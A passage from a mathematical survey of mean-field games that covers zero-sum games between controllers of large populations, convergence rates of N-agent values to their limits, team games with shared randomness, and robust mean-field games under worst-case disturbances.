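A precomputed mean is accurate only if Player 2 does what Player 1 expected when computing it. Suppose that Player 1's agents keep using $z$ while Player 2 changes its average order by $w$. In the worked example, ignoring noise, the error follows

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-P e+1.5\,w,\qquad e(0)=0,$$

and it does not shrink as $N$ grows. Player 2's extra payoff is

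$$\int_0^T\big((1+P^2)e^2-w^2\big)dt.$$

It has no linear term because Player 2's original order was already a best reply. If an error $e$ is present with time $s$ to go, Player 2 can extract at most $K(s)e^2$ from it, where

$$\frac{dK}{ds}=1+P^2-2PK+2.25\,K^2,\qquad K(0)=0.$$

Player 2 starts with $e=0$ and therefore gains nothing while $K$ is finite. Once $K$ has become infinite, its gain has no bound. To find that point, put $K=(Pq-q')/(2.25\,q)$, which turns the equation into

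$$q''=-(1.25+2P^2)\,q,\qquad q(0)=1,\quad q'(0)=0.$$

$K$ becomes infinite where $q$ first reaches zero. A numerical solution puts this at $s\approx1.247$.

This horizon lies between the two thresholds of the previous section, 1.047 for fixed plans and 1.405 for rules that respond to the actual mean. Between 1.247 and 1.405, Player 1 therefore has a good strategy in the game with $N$ agents, but the rule with the precomputed mean does not protect Player 1 at any population size.

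With noise, the error $e$ is never exactly zero, and Player 2 can exploit the fluctuations even on short horizons. The exploitability of Player 1's rule, meaning the most the opponent can gain above $V^N$ by responding to it, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\int_0^T(K-\Pi)\,ds$$

when all agents start at the same point. If Player 2 relies on the precomputed mean and Player 1 responds, the corresponding loss is $\frac{\sigma^2}N\int_0^T(\Pi-L)\,ds$, where $dL/ds=1-0.25P^2+1.5PL-L^2$ and $L(0)=0$. The function $L$ stays finite on every horizon.

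| Horizon $T$ | $V^N-V$ | Exploitability of Player 1's rule with a precomputed mean | Exploitability of Player 2's rule with a precomputed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.214/N$ | $0.020/N$ | $0.149/N$ |
| 1.2 | $0.567/N$ | $0.301/N$ | $0.447/N$ |
| 1.3 | $1.006/N$ | unlimited | $0.849/N$ |

At $T=1$, Player 1 loses almost nothing by ignoring the actual mean, and less than Player 2 does. By $T=1.3$, only Player 1 risks a serious loss by ignoring it.

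Player 1 could avoid the danger without observing the mean by ordering $u^i=-\Pi X^i$. The average order is then $-\Pi m^N$, which is the right response to whatever Player 2 does to the mean. But the agents correct their individual deviations with gain $\Pi$ instead of $P$, and this overcorrection adds a cost that does not fall as $N$ grows.

The same problem affects the approximate strategy of Baharloo and colleagues, in which the followers observe the mean only occasionally or never. Between observations, each follower updates an estimate of the mean by assuming that the adversary's average disturbance takes its saddle-point value. Baharloo and colleagues argue that the estimate converges to the true mean as the number of followers $n$ grows, and state a rate of $1/n$. However, their definition of an approximate saddle point takes the worst case over all disturbances, and a different average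 disturbance makes the estimate wrong for every $n$.

A continuous-time version of their model without the leader shows that this matters. Let $dX^i=(u^i+d^i)dt+\sigma\,dW^i$, with weight 1 on the agents' squared states and on control effort, weight $\gamma^2=2$ on the disturbances and an extra weight $\bar Q$ on the squared mean. The exact saddle point exists for every horizon. Suppose the agents never observe the mean. The equation for $K$ becomes

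$$\frac{dK}{ds}=1+\bar Q+P^2-2PK+\tfrac12K^2,$$

and $P$ tends to $\sqrt2$ on long horizons. The right-hand side is then at least $\bar Q-1$. If $\bar Q>1$, it stays positive, $K$ becomes infinite, and the strategy has no guarantee on a long enough horizon. Occasional observations of the mean help because each one resets the error.

### Rates for games with one deviating agent

Most published error bounds are for selfish agents and allow only one agent to deviate. There are two ways to derive them. The fixed-point approach starts from an infinite crowd, as in the definition of a mean-field game. The direct approach solves the game with $N$ players first and then lets $N$ grow, as the calculation for two controllers did. The systems of equations for $N$ players are large, but the direct approach avoids the fixed-point problem, which can often be proved solvable only under restrictive conditions.

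Liang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Strategies for Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*, use the direct approach to compare fixed plans with feedback rules. The two kinds of Nash equilibrium differ for finite $N$, but their strategies and solvability conditions coincide in the limit. A selfish agent in an infinite crowd cannot move the mean, so it solves a control problem with one decision maker, in which fixed plans and feedback rules are equivalent. When two controllers face each other, the two do not agree at any population size, because player 2 can give all agents the same extra push whatever $N$ is. Fixed plans and feedback rules therefore keep separate thresholds.

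In *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, Cong, Shi and Wang (2025) apply the direct approach to common noise whose strength depends on the state, the control and the mean. Some of the unknowns are zero in the limit, and two Riccati equations suffice to construct each agent's strategy. In *General Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Stochastic Differential Game with Common Noise*, Si and Shi (2025) also allow an indefinite weight on the control. They find that the direct and fixed-point approaches give identical strategies, and they prove an $\varepsilon$-Nash property with $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt N$. The deviating agent may use the starting states and shocks of all agents, while the others know only their own and the common noise.

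The slower rate of $1/\sqrt N$ usually comes from the method of proof. Suppose a cost contains $(z+e)^2$, where $z$ is the predicted mean and $e$ is the error, so that the cost differs from its limit by $2ze+e^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average size of $2ze$ by $2|z|\sqrt{\mathbb E[e^2]}$, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$. This bound depends only on the size of $e$, but positive and negative values of $e$ cancel on average.

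Huang and Yang avoid the inequality by calculating the costs explicitly. They compare the cost when all agents use the limiting strategies with the cost when one agent switches to its best response. Although that agent sees the states of all $N$ agents, its improvement is only of order $1/N$. In their companion paper on cooperating agents, *Linear quadratic mean field social optimization* (2020), the population's total loss from using the limiting strategies stays bounded as $N$ grows, so the loss per agent is of order $1/N$.

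 The total cost itself grows in proportion to $N$, so the relative loss disappears.

*Linear-quadratic mean field games with Volterra dynamics* obtains $\varepsilon\le c/\sqrt N$ using Cauchy–Schwarz. The proof first rules out very large deviations. The deviating agent's cost grows at least linearly with the size of its deviation, so no deviation beyond a threshold independent of $N$ can benefit the agent. Only moderate deviations then need a detailed estimate. In the opposite direction, *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control* (2026) studies how the equilibria of the $N$-player games approach the mean-field equilibrium when agents also control their own noise.

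| Result | Who may deviate | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers who observe the empirical mean (calculation above) | A whole side | No gain from deviating; the value differs from the limit by $1/N$ |
| Two controllers with a precomputed mean (calculation above) | A whole side | $1/N$ on short horizons, unlimited on longer ones |
| Arabneydi and Mahajan, one team | Nobody | $T/N$ |
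| Huang and Yang, selfish agents | One agent | $1/N$ |
| Si and Shi, selfish agents | One agent | $1/\sqrt N$ |
| *Linear-quadratic mean field games with Volterra dynamics* | One agent | $1/\sqrt N$ |

Even a bound with a good rate for one deviating agent does not carry over to a deviating side, because a whole side can make the error $e$ arbitrarily large. *Independent RL for Cooperative-Competitive Agents* (2024) studies a setting closer to the game between two controllers, in which several linear-quadratic teams of cooperating agents compete. The limiting equilibrium is approximately an equilibrium for teams of finite size. The equilibrium strategies depend on an agent's own state and the average state, the same information that the exact saddle point for $N$ agents requires.

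## When does the limit approximate games that are not linear-quadratic?

In the linear-quadratic game, the value with $N$ agents differs from its limit by an explicit term of order $1/N$. Most other games have no explicit solution, so one has to compare the equations that the $N$-agent value and the limiting value satisfy. If the limiting value is smooth, this comparison again gives an error of order $1/N$. But values of games often have kinks, and then the known error bounds are much weaker.

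### Comparing the two equations

Let each of $N$ agents follow

$$dX^i_t = b(X^i_t,u^i_t,v^i_t,\mu^N_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW^i_t,$$

where $\mu^N_t$ is the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/N$ on each agent's state. Player 1 chooses all the $u^i$ and Player 2 all the $v^i$. The payoff is

$$J^N=\mathbb E\Big[\int_0^T\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(X^i_t,u^i_t,v^i_t,\mu^N_t)\,dt+G(\mu^N_T)\Big].$$

This is an ordinary stochastic game with a large state, so its upper value $V^N(t,x^1,\dots,x^N)$ solves Isaacs's equation

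$$\partial_tV^N+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H\big(x^i,\,N\nabla_{x^i}V^N,\,\mu^N\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^N\Delta_{x^i}V^N=0,\qquad H(x,p,\mu)=\min_u\max_v\{b\cdot p+L\}.$$

The symbol $\Delta_{x^i}$ stands for the sum of the second derivatives in agent $i$'s position.

Now insert the limiting value $V(t,\mu^N)$ into this equation. The terms with first derivatives match those of the Bellman–Isaacs equation on distributions exactly. The noise term does not quite match, because differentiating twice in $x^i$ also picks up the effect of agent $i$ on the distribution that determines its own sensitivity. This leaves over

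$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^N\mathrm{tr}\,\partial_\mu\partial_\mu V(t,\mu^N)(x^i,x^i),$$

where $\partial_\mu\partial_\mu V(x,y)$ measures how the sensitivity at $x$ changes when the agents at $y$ move. If this second derivative is bounded, the leftover is at most $C/N$, and the two values differ by at most $CT/N$. In the scalar linear-quadratic game $\partial_\mu\partial_\mu V=2(\Pi-P)$, so the leftover is $\sigma^2(\Pi-P)/N$. Its integral over time is the exact correction for agents that start at given points.

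This argument doesn't use convexity, so it covers games as well as problems with one planner. Without private noise there is no remainder, and the two values agree for every $N$. Common noise adds no remainder either, because it moves the whole distribution at once in both equations.

### Convergence without smoothness

The value of the crowd chase has a kink where the evaders can only just escape, so a second derivative need not exist. Daudin, Jackson and Seeger (2023) proved convergence for games with private noise without assuming that the value is smooth, in *Well-posedness of Hamilton-Jacobi equations in the Wasserstein space*. Their $N$-agent game is the one above with $\sigma=\sqrt2$ and no common noise. The agents move on a torus, a box whose opposite sides are joined, and the action sets are compact. $b$ and $L$ are continuous, and Lipschitz in the position and the distribution with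 the same constant for all actions. The terminal payoff $G$ is also Lipschitz. Each player may give each agent a different order, which may depend on the noise of all $N$ agents.

The Lipschitz condition is stated in the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures the average distance that mass travels, whereas Wasserstein-2 uses the root-mean-square distance. If one agent jumps a distance $d$, the crowd's distribution changes by $d/N$ in Wasserstein-1 and by up to $d/\sqrt N$ in Wasserstein-2. The condition therefore limits the influence of a single agent to order $1/N$. It excludes the crowd's standard deviation as a terminal payoff, because if all agents are at one point and one of them jumps away by $d$, the standard deviation rises from 0 to about $d/\sqrt N$.

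With $V^{N,+}$ and $V^{N,-}$ for the upper and lower values, the result is

$$\sup_{t,\;x^1,\dots,x^N}\big|V^{N,\pm}(t,x^1,\dots,x^N)-V^\pm(t,\mu^N)\big|\longrightarrow0\qquad\text{as }N\to\infty.$$

The convergence is uniform over all starting positions, so the agents need not start at random. If Isaacs's condition also holds at every position, then $V^+=V^-$. The upper and lower equations for $N$ agents also coincide in that case, so the game with $N$ agents has a value for every $N$.

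If Isaacs's condition fails, adding agents does not necessarily close the gap between the upper and lower values. For example, suppose each agent's velocity is the product of two orders, one from each player, and each order is $-1$ or $1$. If the payoff is the average final state, the upper and lower values differ by $2T$ for every $N$.

Daudin and colleagues describe their result as the first rigorous proof that this noisy game has a value under Isaacs's condition. Cosso and Pham's earlier argument used the lifted equation, which private noise makes singular.

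The proof uses a comparison principle, under which no subsolution of the equation exceeds any supersolution. A subsolution needs to pass the viscosity test only for smooth functions that touch it from above, and a supersolution only for those that touch it from below. Since a solution is both a subsolution and a supersolution, the equation has at most one solution.

To prove convergence from uniqueness, Daudin and colleagues first show that if agent $i$ moves by $\delta$, $V^N$ changes by at most $C\delta/N$, where $C$ does not depend on $N$. The steepness of $V^N$ is therefore bounded by the same constant for all $N$. Since the distributions on a torus form a compact space, any sequence of these functions has a uniformly convergent subsequence. Every possible limit solves the limiting equation, which has only one solution, so the whole sequence converges to it. This argument proves that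 the error vanishes but gives no rate.

The comparison principle itself is the hard part. The usual proof supposes that a subsolution $U_1$ exceeds a supersolution $U_2$ somewhere. It then maximises

$$U_1(t,\mu)-U_2(t,\nu)-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{dist}(\mu,\nu)^2 .$$

At the maximum, the penalty provides a test function for both $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the two resulting inequalities contradict each other as $\varepsilon\to0$. This requires a distance whose square is differentiable, and the squared Wasserstein distances are not differentiable everywhere. Daudin and colleagues use a weaker distance whose square is smooth. It is the largest difference between the two crowds' averages of a function $f$, over all $f$ whose derivatives up to some high order are suitably bounded. But the argument then works only if $U_1$ or $U_2$ is Lipschitz in this weaker distance, and solutions usually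 are not.

They get round this by constructing a third function that is regular enough and lies between $U_1$ and $U_2$, up to a small error. They smooth $H$ and $G$ slightly, solve the equation for $N$ agents, and average the solution over agents drawn independently from $\mu$:

$$\hat V^N(t,\mu)=\mathbb E\big[V^N(t,\xi^1,\dots,\xi^N)\big],\qquad \xi^i\text{ independent with distribution }\mu.$$

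Private noise smooths $V^N$ and keeps its derivatives in any one agent's position, including the higher ones, of order $1/N$. The limit of $\hat V^N$ is therefore Lipschitz in the weak distance, so the finite games can be used to prove uniqueness in the infinite game. Without private noise, these bounds fail in general, even for smooth data, and the method does not apply.

The theorem about the equations also allows common noise of constant strength, so the values of the $N$-agent game with such noise converge to the solution of the limiting equation. But a proof that this solution is the value of a limiting game is missing, because Daudin and colleagues take that step from Cosso and Pham, who treat only private noise.

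### How fast the values converge

Error bounds came earlier for problems with a single planner. Daudin, Jackson and Seeger (2025), in *Error estimates for finite-dimensional approximations of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations*, report that the first general bound was $N^{-\gamma}$, with an unspecified exponent $\gamma$ depending on the dimension. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2024), in *Convergence rate of particle system for second-order PDEs on Wasserstein space*, note that Daudin, Delarue and Jackson later obtained $1/\sqrt N$ for problems without common noise, under convexity assumptions.

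The proof of the $1/\sqrt N$ rate relies on only one side optimising. The value for a minimiser is the lowest of many cost functions, one for each plan. If these are smooth, the value can have sharp ridges, where two plans are equally good, but no sharp valleys. A maximiser creates sharp valleys in the same way. The value of a game can have both, so it can lack the one-sided regularity that the proof relies on.

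Bayraktar and colleagues obtain a rate without convexity. They extend $V^N$ from $N$-point configurations to all distributions by

$$\inf_{x^1,\dots,x^N}\Big\{V^N(t,x^1,\dots,x^N)+\frac1{2\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{dist}(\mu^N,\mu)^2\Big\},$$

using a weak distance of the kind described above and a similar penalty for time. The result is a supersolution of the limiting equation up to an error that they can estimate, so the comparison principle of Daudin and colleagues bounds the limiting value from above. A supremum gives the other direction. With states in $d$ dimensions, the error is at most a constant times

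$$N^{-1/6}\ (d=1),\qquad N^{-1/6}(\log N)^{1/3}\ (d=2),\qquad N^{-1/(3d)}\ (d\ge3).$$

Their paper does not mention games, but Isaacs's equation has the form it requires if $H$ and $G$ both have $\lfloor d/2\rfloor+3$ derivatives, which is four in three dimensions. Speed limits alone are enough to break this condition. In the chase, $H=-|p|$ has a kink at $p=0$, where both players switch direction.

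A suitable cost of effort can remove the kink. Suppose Player 1 can push an agent at $x$ with velocity $a(x)w$, where $|w|\le1$, at the cost $a(x)(1-\sqrt{1-|w|^2})$, and Player 2 has the same options with $b(x)$ in place of $a(x)$. Working out the minimum and the maximum gives

$$H(x,p)=\big(b(x)-a(x)\big)\Big(\sqrt{1+|p|^2}-1\Big).$$

This is smooth if $a$ and $b$ are. For large $|p|$ it behaves like the $H$ of a chase with speed limits $a$ and $b$. It is convex in $p$ where Player 2 is faster and concave where Player 1 is faster, so results for a single planner do not cover it. The bound of Bayraktar and colleagues applies if $G$ is also smooth, for example if $G$ is a smooth function of the crowd's average of some smooth quantity.

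Their method relies on private noise. The 2025 paper by Daudin and colleagues treats agents without private noise and needs only Lipschitz data, so $H$ may have kinks. On unbounded space without any noise, the error is at most of order $N^{-1/3}$ for $d=1$ and $N^{-1/(5d)}$ for $d\ge3$, with a constant that grows with the agents' average squared distance from the origin. With common noise, the bound for $d\ge3$ weakens to order $N^{-1/(7d)}$.

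The proof compares the limiting crowd with one made up of $N$ equal groups, each represented by a single agent. The members of a group should be close together and steered in similar directions, because one agent can be steered in only one direction at a time. In one dimension, grouping the crowd by its order along the line achieves both. In higher dimensions, Daudin and colleagues first divide the crowd by one criterion and then divide each part by the other. This leaves fewer groups for each criterion, which makes the convergence rate worse.

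They also sketch a better bound of $N^{-1/2}$ for $d=1$ and $N^{-1/(4d)}$ for $d\ge3$ when the agents move on a torus without noise. The long-horizon game of Bayraktar and Zitridis meets the conditions. Its $H$ has a kink at the threshold above which Player 2 pushes but is Lipschitz on bounded sets, and the other terms depend on the crowd only through an average. The game's upper and lower values both equal the solution of the limiting equation. For a fixed horizon, the two papers together therefore give a rate for a zero-sum game, though neither paper states this rate.

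An example in the 2025 paper limits how much these bounds can improve. Player 2 has no influence, and a planner moves a crowd for one unit of time. The planner's cost is half the squared speed, plus the Wasserstein-2 distance at the end between the crowd and the uniform distribution on a unit cube. Suppose $N$ agents start in the arrangement closest to uniform, at distance $r_N$. They can never get closer, so the planner's cost is at least $r_N$. In the limiting problem, the planner can split the mass at each starting point and spread it over the surrounding region, at a cost of at most $r_N^2/2$. The two values therefore differ by at least $r_N-r_N^2/2$. On a line, $r_N=1/(2\sqrt3\,N)$, which is about 0.0003 for a thousand agents. In three dimensions, a thousand agents on a $10\times10\times10$ grid are at distance 0.05 from uniform. In dimension $d$, $r_N$ decreases like $N^{-1/d}$, so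 without private noise no bound for Lipschitz data can decrease faster.

In high dimensions, the proven rates are much slower than the rate in the example. In three dimensions, halving the error at the example's rate of $N^{-1/3}$ takes 8 times as many agents. Halving the proven bound takes 512 times as many at the rate of Bayraktar and colleagues, and 4,096 times as many at the noiseless torus rate. Daudin and colleagues call the rates in their main theorem "almost certainly not optimal".

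### Two teams with finitely many states

Convergence of the values does not guarantee a strategy that works with $N$ agents. In the linear-quadratic example with $T=1.3$, the values converge at rate $1/N$, yet Player 1 can suffer unlimited losses at every population size if it uses a rule with a precomputed mean. Showing that a strategy works requires a bound on its exploitability. Guan and colleagues prove such a bound for a discrete-time game in which a Blue team of $N_1$ agents maximises and a Red team of $N_2$ agents minimises.

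The main difficulty is that the coordinators in the limiting game prescribe one rule per team, whereas real opponents may all behave differently. Suppose Blue agents in state $x$ take action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$, and let $f(x'\mid x,a,\mu,\nu)$ be the probability of moving to $x'$ when the teams have distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$. An infinite Blue team then moves to the distribution

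$$\mu'(x')=\sum_x\mu(x)\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,f(x'\mid x,a,\mu,\nu).$$

Varying $\pi$ gives the set $\mathcal R(\mu,\nu)$ of distributions that Blue can reach in one step. Suppose the agents of a finite team use different rules $\pi_i$, and let $\bar\pi(a\mid x)$ be the average of the rules of the agents in state $x$. Because the formula is linear in $\pi$, the team's expected next distribution is the one an infinite team would reach if all its agents used $\bar\pi$. The agents' random moves are independent, so the actual distribution differs from the expected one by order $1/\sqrt{N_1}$. The team therefore cannot move far outside $\mathcal R(\mu,\nu)$, whatever rules its agents use.

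In the two-node game, for instance, suppose 100 Blue agents are at node 1, where an attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.625. Blue can order 50 of them to leave and 50 to stay, or it can tell each agent to decide by tossing a fair coin. Either way, an expected 31.25% of the team reaches node 2. The standard deviation of that fraction is 0.034 with separate orders and 0.046 with coins, so separate orders only reduce a fluctuation that vanishes in large teams.

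The coordinators can thus choose distributions directly. If $\mathcal S(\mu,\nu)$ is the set that Red can reach, the lower value satisfies

$$V^-_t(\mu,\nu)=r_t(\mu,\nu)+\max_{\mu'\in\mathcal R(\mu,\nu)}\;\min_{\nu'\in\mathcal S(\mu,\nu)}V^-_{t+1}(\mu',\nu'),$$

and the upper value satisfies the same equation with the minimum taken first. Each Blue agent then applies the rule that leads to the best $\mu'$. Guan and colleagues show that if one team does this, the other can gain at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt{\min(N_1,N_2)}$ by exploiting it, even if its members use different rules. The smaller team sets the rate because its distribution fluctuates more, so a team of 10,000 that faces 100 opponents gets the guarantee for 100. Their numerical examples agree with the theorem.

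The strategy responds to both teams' actual distributions, so a joint deviation cannot make it outdated, as it does a precomputed mean.

### Why the payoff must be Lipschitz

The rate depends on the rewards and transition probabilities being Lipschitz in $\mu$ and $\nu$, so that a small error in the distribution causes only a small error in later payoffs. Variations on the two-node game show what happens when the reward changes sharply. If all $N_1$ Blue agents start at node 1 and try to leave, exactly 62.5% arrive in the limit. In a finite team, the fraction that arrives has standard deviation $0.484/\sqrt{N_1}$, and its average distance from 0.625 is about $0.39/\sqrt{N_1}$.

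If Blue's reward is minus the distance between this fraction and 0.625, the limiting value is 0, while the finite team can achieve at most about $-0.39/\sqrt{N_1}$. This reward is Lipschitz, so the rate $1/\sqrt N$ cannot be improved in general. The gap is this large because the reward has a kink at 0.625. Under a smooth reward, upward and downward errors would largely cancel, as they do in the linear-quadratic game.

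Now suppose the reward is 1 if at least 62.5% of the team arrives and 0 otherwise. The limiting value is 1, but a large finite team falls short about half the time, so its expected reward tends to ½. If Blue could also earn a sure 0.8 by keeping everyone at node 1, leaving would still be optimal in the limiting game, but at every large team size Blue would earn about 0.3 less by leaving than by staying.

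A steep but continuous reward is an intermediate case. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 as the fraction goes from 0.615 to 0.625, the loss is about 0.19 with 10,000 agents and 0.02 with a million. The theorem applies, but the constant in front of $1/\sqrt N$ is so large that the limit is a poor approximation for most realistic teams.

### Shared randomness within a team

The guarantee secures only the lower value for Blue and the upper value for Red, and the two can differ. Guan and colleagues give an example without a Nash equilibrium. A one-step game in which agents move freely between two nodes shows how this can happen. Blue maximizes the reward $|\mu'-\nu'|$, where $\mu'$ and $\nu'$ are the fractions of Blue and Red that end at node 2. If Blue commits first, Red copies its fraction and the reward is 0. If Red commits first, its best choice is $\nu'=\frac12$, and Blue gets $\frac12$ by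 sending all its agents to the same node.

With one agent on each side, Blue can secure an expected reward of ½ by tossing a fair coin. In a large team, private coin tosses average out by the law of large numbers, which makes the limit tractable but also lets Red predict how Blue will be distributed. If 100 Blue agents each toss a fair coin, about half of them end at each node, and a Red team that splits evenly holds the expected reward to about 0.04. If one coin toss decides for the whole Blue team, the expected reward is ½ at every team size, because the average of $\nu'$ and $1-\nu'$ is ½ for any $\nu'$ Red chooses.

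Shared randomness can also help a team divide roles. In Arabneydi and Mahajan's example of two agents who should make different choices, a shared coin can decide who chooses 1, so neither needs a fixed role. The resulting strategy is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the agents does not change the joint distribution of their choices, but the choices are not independent. In a large team that only has to split evenly, private coins do almost as well, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$.

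According to Guan and colleagues, Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel proved in 2023 that games between teams with continuous states and actions have equilibria under suitable conditions on what the agents know. The equilibrium is exchangeable within each finite team, and in the infinite limit all members of a team use the same rule. They also showed that large teams do not need shared randomness for an approximate equilibrium. Their existence proof requires each team's set of best responses to be convex. This fails in the example with the reward $|\mu'-\nu'|$ when agents randomise privately, because Blue's only best responses to $\nu'=\frac12$ are 0 and 1. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel studied how the existence of equilibria between teams depends on the agents' information.

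Shared randomness does not weaken the guarantee of Guan and colleagues. Once Blue has fixed its strategy, a Red team that randomises jointly gets an average of the payoffs of its possible plans, which is no better than the payoff of its best single plan.

The table lists the assumptions behind each result. The first four rows concern the values, which already allow either player to change the orders to all agents at once.

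| Result | Main assumptions | Error | Allowed deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth limiting value (calculation above) | Private noise of fixed strength; bounded second derivative in the distribution | $1/N$ | Either player, for all agents |
| Daudin and colleagues, 2023 | Torus; private noise and no common noise; compact action sets; Lipschitz data | Tends to zero, no rate | Either player, for all agents |
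| Bayraktar and colleagues, applied to games | Torus; private noise; smooth $H$ and $G$ | $N^{-1/6}$ for $d=1$, $N^{-1/(3d)}$ for $d\ge3$ | Either player, for all agents |
| Daudin and colleagues, 2025, applied to games | No private or common noise; Lipschitz data | $N^{-1/3}$ for $d=1$, $N^{-1/(5d)}$ for $d\ge3$ | Either player, for all agents |
| Guan and colleagues | Discrete time; finitely many states and actions; Lipschitz data; all agents see both distributions | $1/\sqrt{\min(N_1,N_2)}$ | The whole opposing team, with a different rule for each member |

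## What happens when each agent guards against a worst-case disturbance?

An agent that distrusts its model can guard against an imaginary opponent that represents everything the model leaves out. The numbers in the worked example below are illustrative unless the text cites a paper for them.

### From robustness to a game

Take one agent whose state follows $dx/dt=u+w$ for one unit of time. The agent chooses $u$, does not know $w$, and pays $\int(x^2+u^2)\,dt$. No strategy keeps this cost below a fixed number for every $w$, because a large enough disturbance pushes the state as far as it likes. The agent can ask instead that the cost grow no faster than the energy of the disturbance:

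$$\int_0^1(x^2+u^2)\,dt\;\le\;V+\gamma^2\int_0^1w^2\,dt\qquad\text{for every }w.$$

The smallest $V$ for which this is possible is

$$\min_u\max_w\int_0^1\big(x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2\big)\,dt.$$

This is the value of a zero-sum game in which an adversary picks $w$ and incurs a penalty of $\gamma^2$ per unit of its energy. A lower penalty gives a better guarantee against large disturbances but raises $V$. Control engineers call this approach $H_\infty$ control. They call the penalty a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint caps the energy of $w$. Huang and Huang chose the soft constraint because it is easier to analyse.

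The Riccati equation is $dP/ds=1-(1-1/\gamma^2)P^2$, where $s$ is the time remaining, and the strategies are $u=-Px$ and $w=Px/\gamma^2$. For $\gamma=0.7$, the solution gives $V=1.597\,x_0^2$. The table compares the robust rule $u=-Px$ with the rule that is optimal without a disturbance, with costs in units of $x_0^2$.

| Rule | Cost if $w=0$ | Worst cost net of the adversary's payment, $\gamma=0.7$ |
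|---|---|---|
| Optimal without a disturbance | 0.762 | 1.742 |
| Robust for $\gamma=0.7$ | 0.827 | 1.597 |

The robust agent pays about 9% more when nothing goes wrong, in return for a lower worst case.

### A private disturbance for each agent

Each agent's running cost is now $(x_i-\Gamma m)^2+u_i^2-\gamma^2w_i^2$, where $m$ is the crowd's mean and $w_i$ is the agent's own disturbance. With $\Gamma=0.8$, the first term penalizes the agent for being away from 80% of the mean.

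*Linear quadratic risk-sensitive and robust mean field games*, which Moon and Başar published in 2017, treats private disturbances of this kind, as does *On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fix a path $m_t$ for the mean.
2. Solve the agent's minimax problem against that path. The agent cannot move the mean, so this is an ordinary zero-sum game with a moving target.
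3. Compute the agent's expected state when both it and its adversary play optimally, and require that this equal $m_t$.

For a state equation with drift $ax+\bar am+bu+cv$ and a penalty weight $s$ on $v^2$, completing the squares solves the second step. The solution exists on every horizon if $b^2/r>c^2/s$, where $r$ is the weight on $u^2$, meaning that the agent is stronger than its adversary. The paper states the result as a lower bound on the cost for every pair of controls, but the two squares have opposite signs, so they instead prove a saddle point in feedback rules. For the third step, the paper proves that a unique equilibrium exists if the horizon is short enough.

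In the example, the strategies are $u=-\big(P(x-m)+\Pi m\big)$ and $w=\big(P(x-m)+\Pi m\big)/\gamma^2$, with the same $P$ as before and

$$\frac{d\Pi}{ds}=(1-\Gamma)-\Big(1-\frac1{\gamma^2}\Big)\Pi^2.$$

For $0\le\Gamma\le1$, $\Pi$ stays finite whenever $P$ does, so the equilibrium exists on every horizon on which the minimax problem has a solution.

In the third step, the agents compute the mean as if every agent suffered its worst disturbance at once. With $\gamma=0.7$ and every agent starting at 1, they expect the mean to rise to 1.11 by the end. If no disturbance occurs, the mean falls to 0.94, so the forecast they followed was wrong from the start, and having more agents does not correct it.

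### One disturbance for everybody

A disturbance such as a tax or an interest rate affects all agents together. Huang and Huang study this case with the earlier model, $dx_i=(Ax_i+Bu_i+Gm^N+w)\,dt+D\,dW_i$, where $w$ is the same fixed function of time for every agent. The penalty on $|w|^2$, earlier written $\lambda$, is $\gamma^2$ here. Each agent minimises its worst-case cost, taking the crowd's average control $\bar u$ as given, while the mean state responds to $w$.

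Huang and Huang first solve the adversary's problem for a given $u_i$, which has a unique solution if the payoff is strongly concave in $w$. Since $w$ moves the agent and the crowd by the same amount $z$, it changes the agent's distance from its target by $(1-\Gamma)z$. The concavity condition therefore involves $A+G$ and $1-\Gamma$ but not the agent's control. If $\Gamma=1$ and there is no terminal cost, a common disturbance is harmless because it moves the agent and its target equally.

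The condition also depends on whether displacements grow by themselves, as two numerical cases from the paper show. Both use $G=0.25$, $Q=1$, $\Gamma=0.8$ and a disturbance penalty of 1. With $A=0.5$ they grow, and the condition holds only up to a horizon of about 2.76. (The paper prints 2.752, but its formula gives 2.762.) With $A=-0.5$ the condition holds for every horizon. In that case, a steady disturbance $w$ moves the mean to $4w$ and leaves the agent $0.8w$ from its target. This adds $0.64w^2$ per unit of time to the agent's cost, less than the adversary's penalty.

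The agent then minimises its worst-case cost. This second problem is always convex with a margin, because for each fixed $w$ the cost is convex in $u_i$ with a margin that the weight $R$ on effort provides, and taking the maximum over $w$ preserves this property. Huang and Huang assume this convexity and give a sufficient condition for it in terms of $R$, but the assumption is unnecessary.

The optimal controls must also average to $\bar u$. This requirement leads to three linear differential equations, for the mean, the adversary's marginal gain and the agent's marginal cost, with conditions at both ends of the horizon. A contraction argument gives a solution on short horizons. With $A=0.5$, $B=1$ and $R=1.5$, it works for $T=1.3$, well short of 2.76. Such estimates can be too cautious, according to the paper, which also gives a determinant test that does not need a short horizon.

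### Why the bound holds for every disturbance

The main theorem of Huang and Huang says that the resulting strategies $\hat u_1,\dots,\hat u_N$ form a robust $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the game with $N$ agents, so no agent can lower its worst-case cost by more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. The bound is

$$\varepsilon=O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\big|m^N(0)-m_0\big|\Big).$$

The second term is the gap between the agents' actual initial average and the value $m_0$ used in the calculation. Adding agents shrinks this gap only if the initial average converges to $m_0$. If the initial states are random and independent, only the average of their expected values has to be close to $m_0$.

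One might expect the forecast of the mean to fail under a violent disturbance. It does not, because the forecast $\bar m$ is a function of $w$. It solves $d\bar m/dt=(A+G)\bar m+B\bar u+w$, and the error $e=m^N-\bar m$ obeys

$$de=\big((A+G)e+B(\hat u^N-\bar u)\big)dt+\frac DN\sum_{j=1}^NdW_j,$$

where $\hat u^N$ is the average of the agents' controls. The disturbance has cancelled, so the error is equally small for all $w$.

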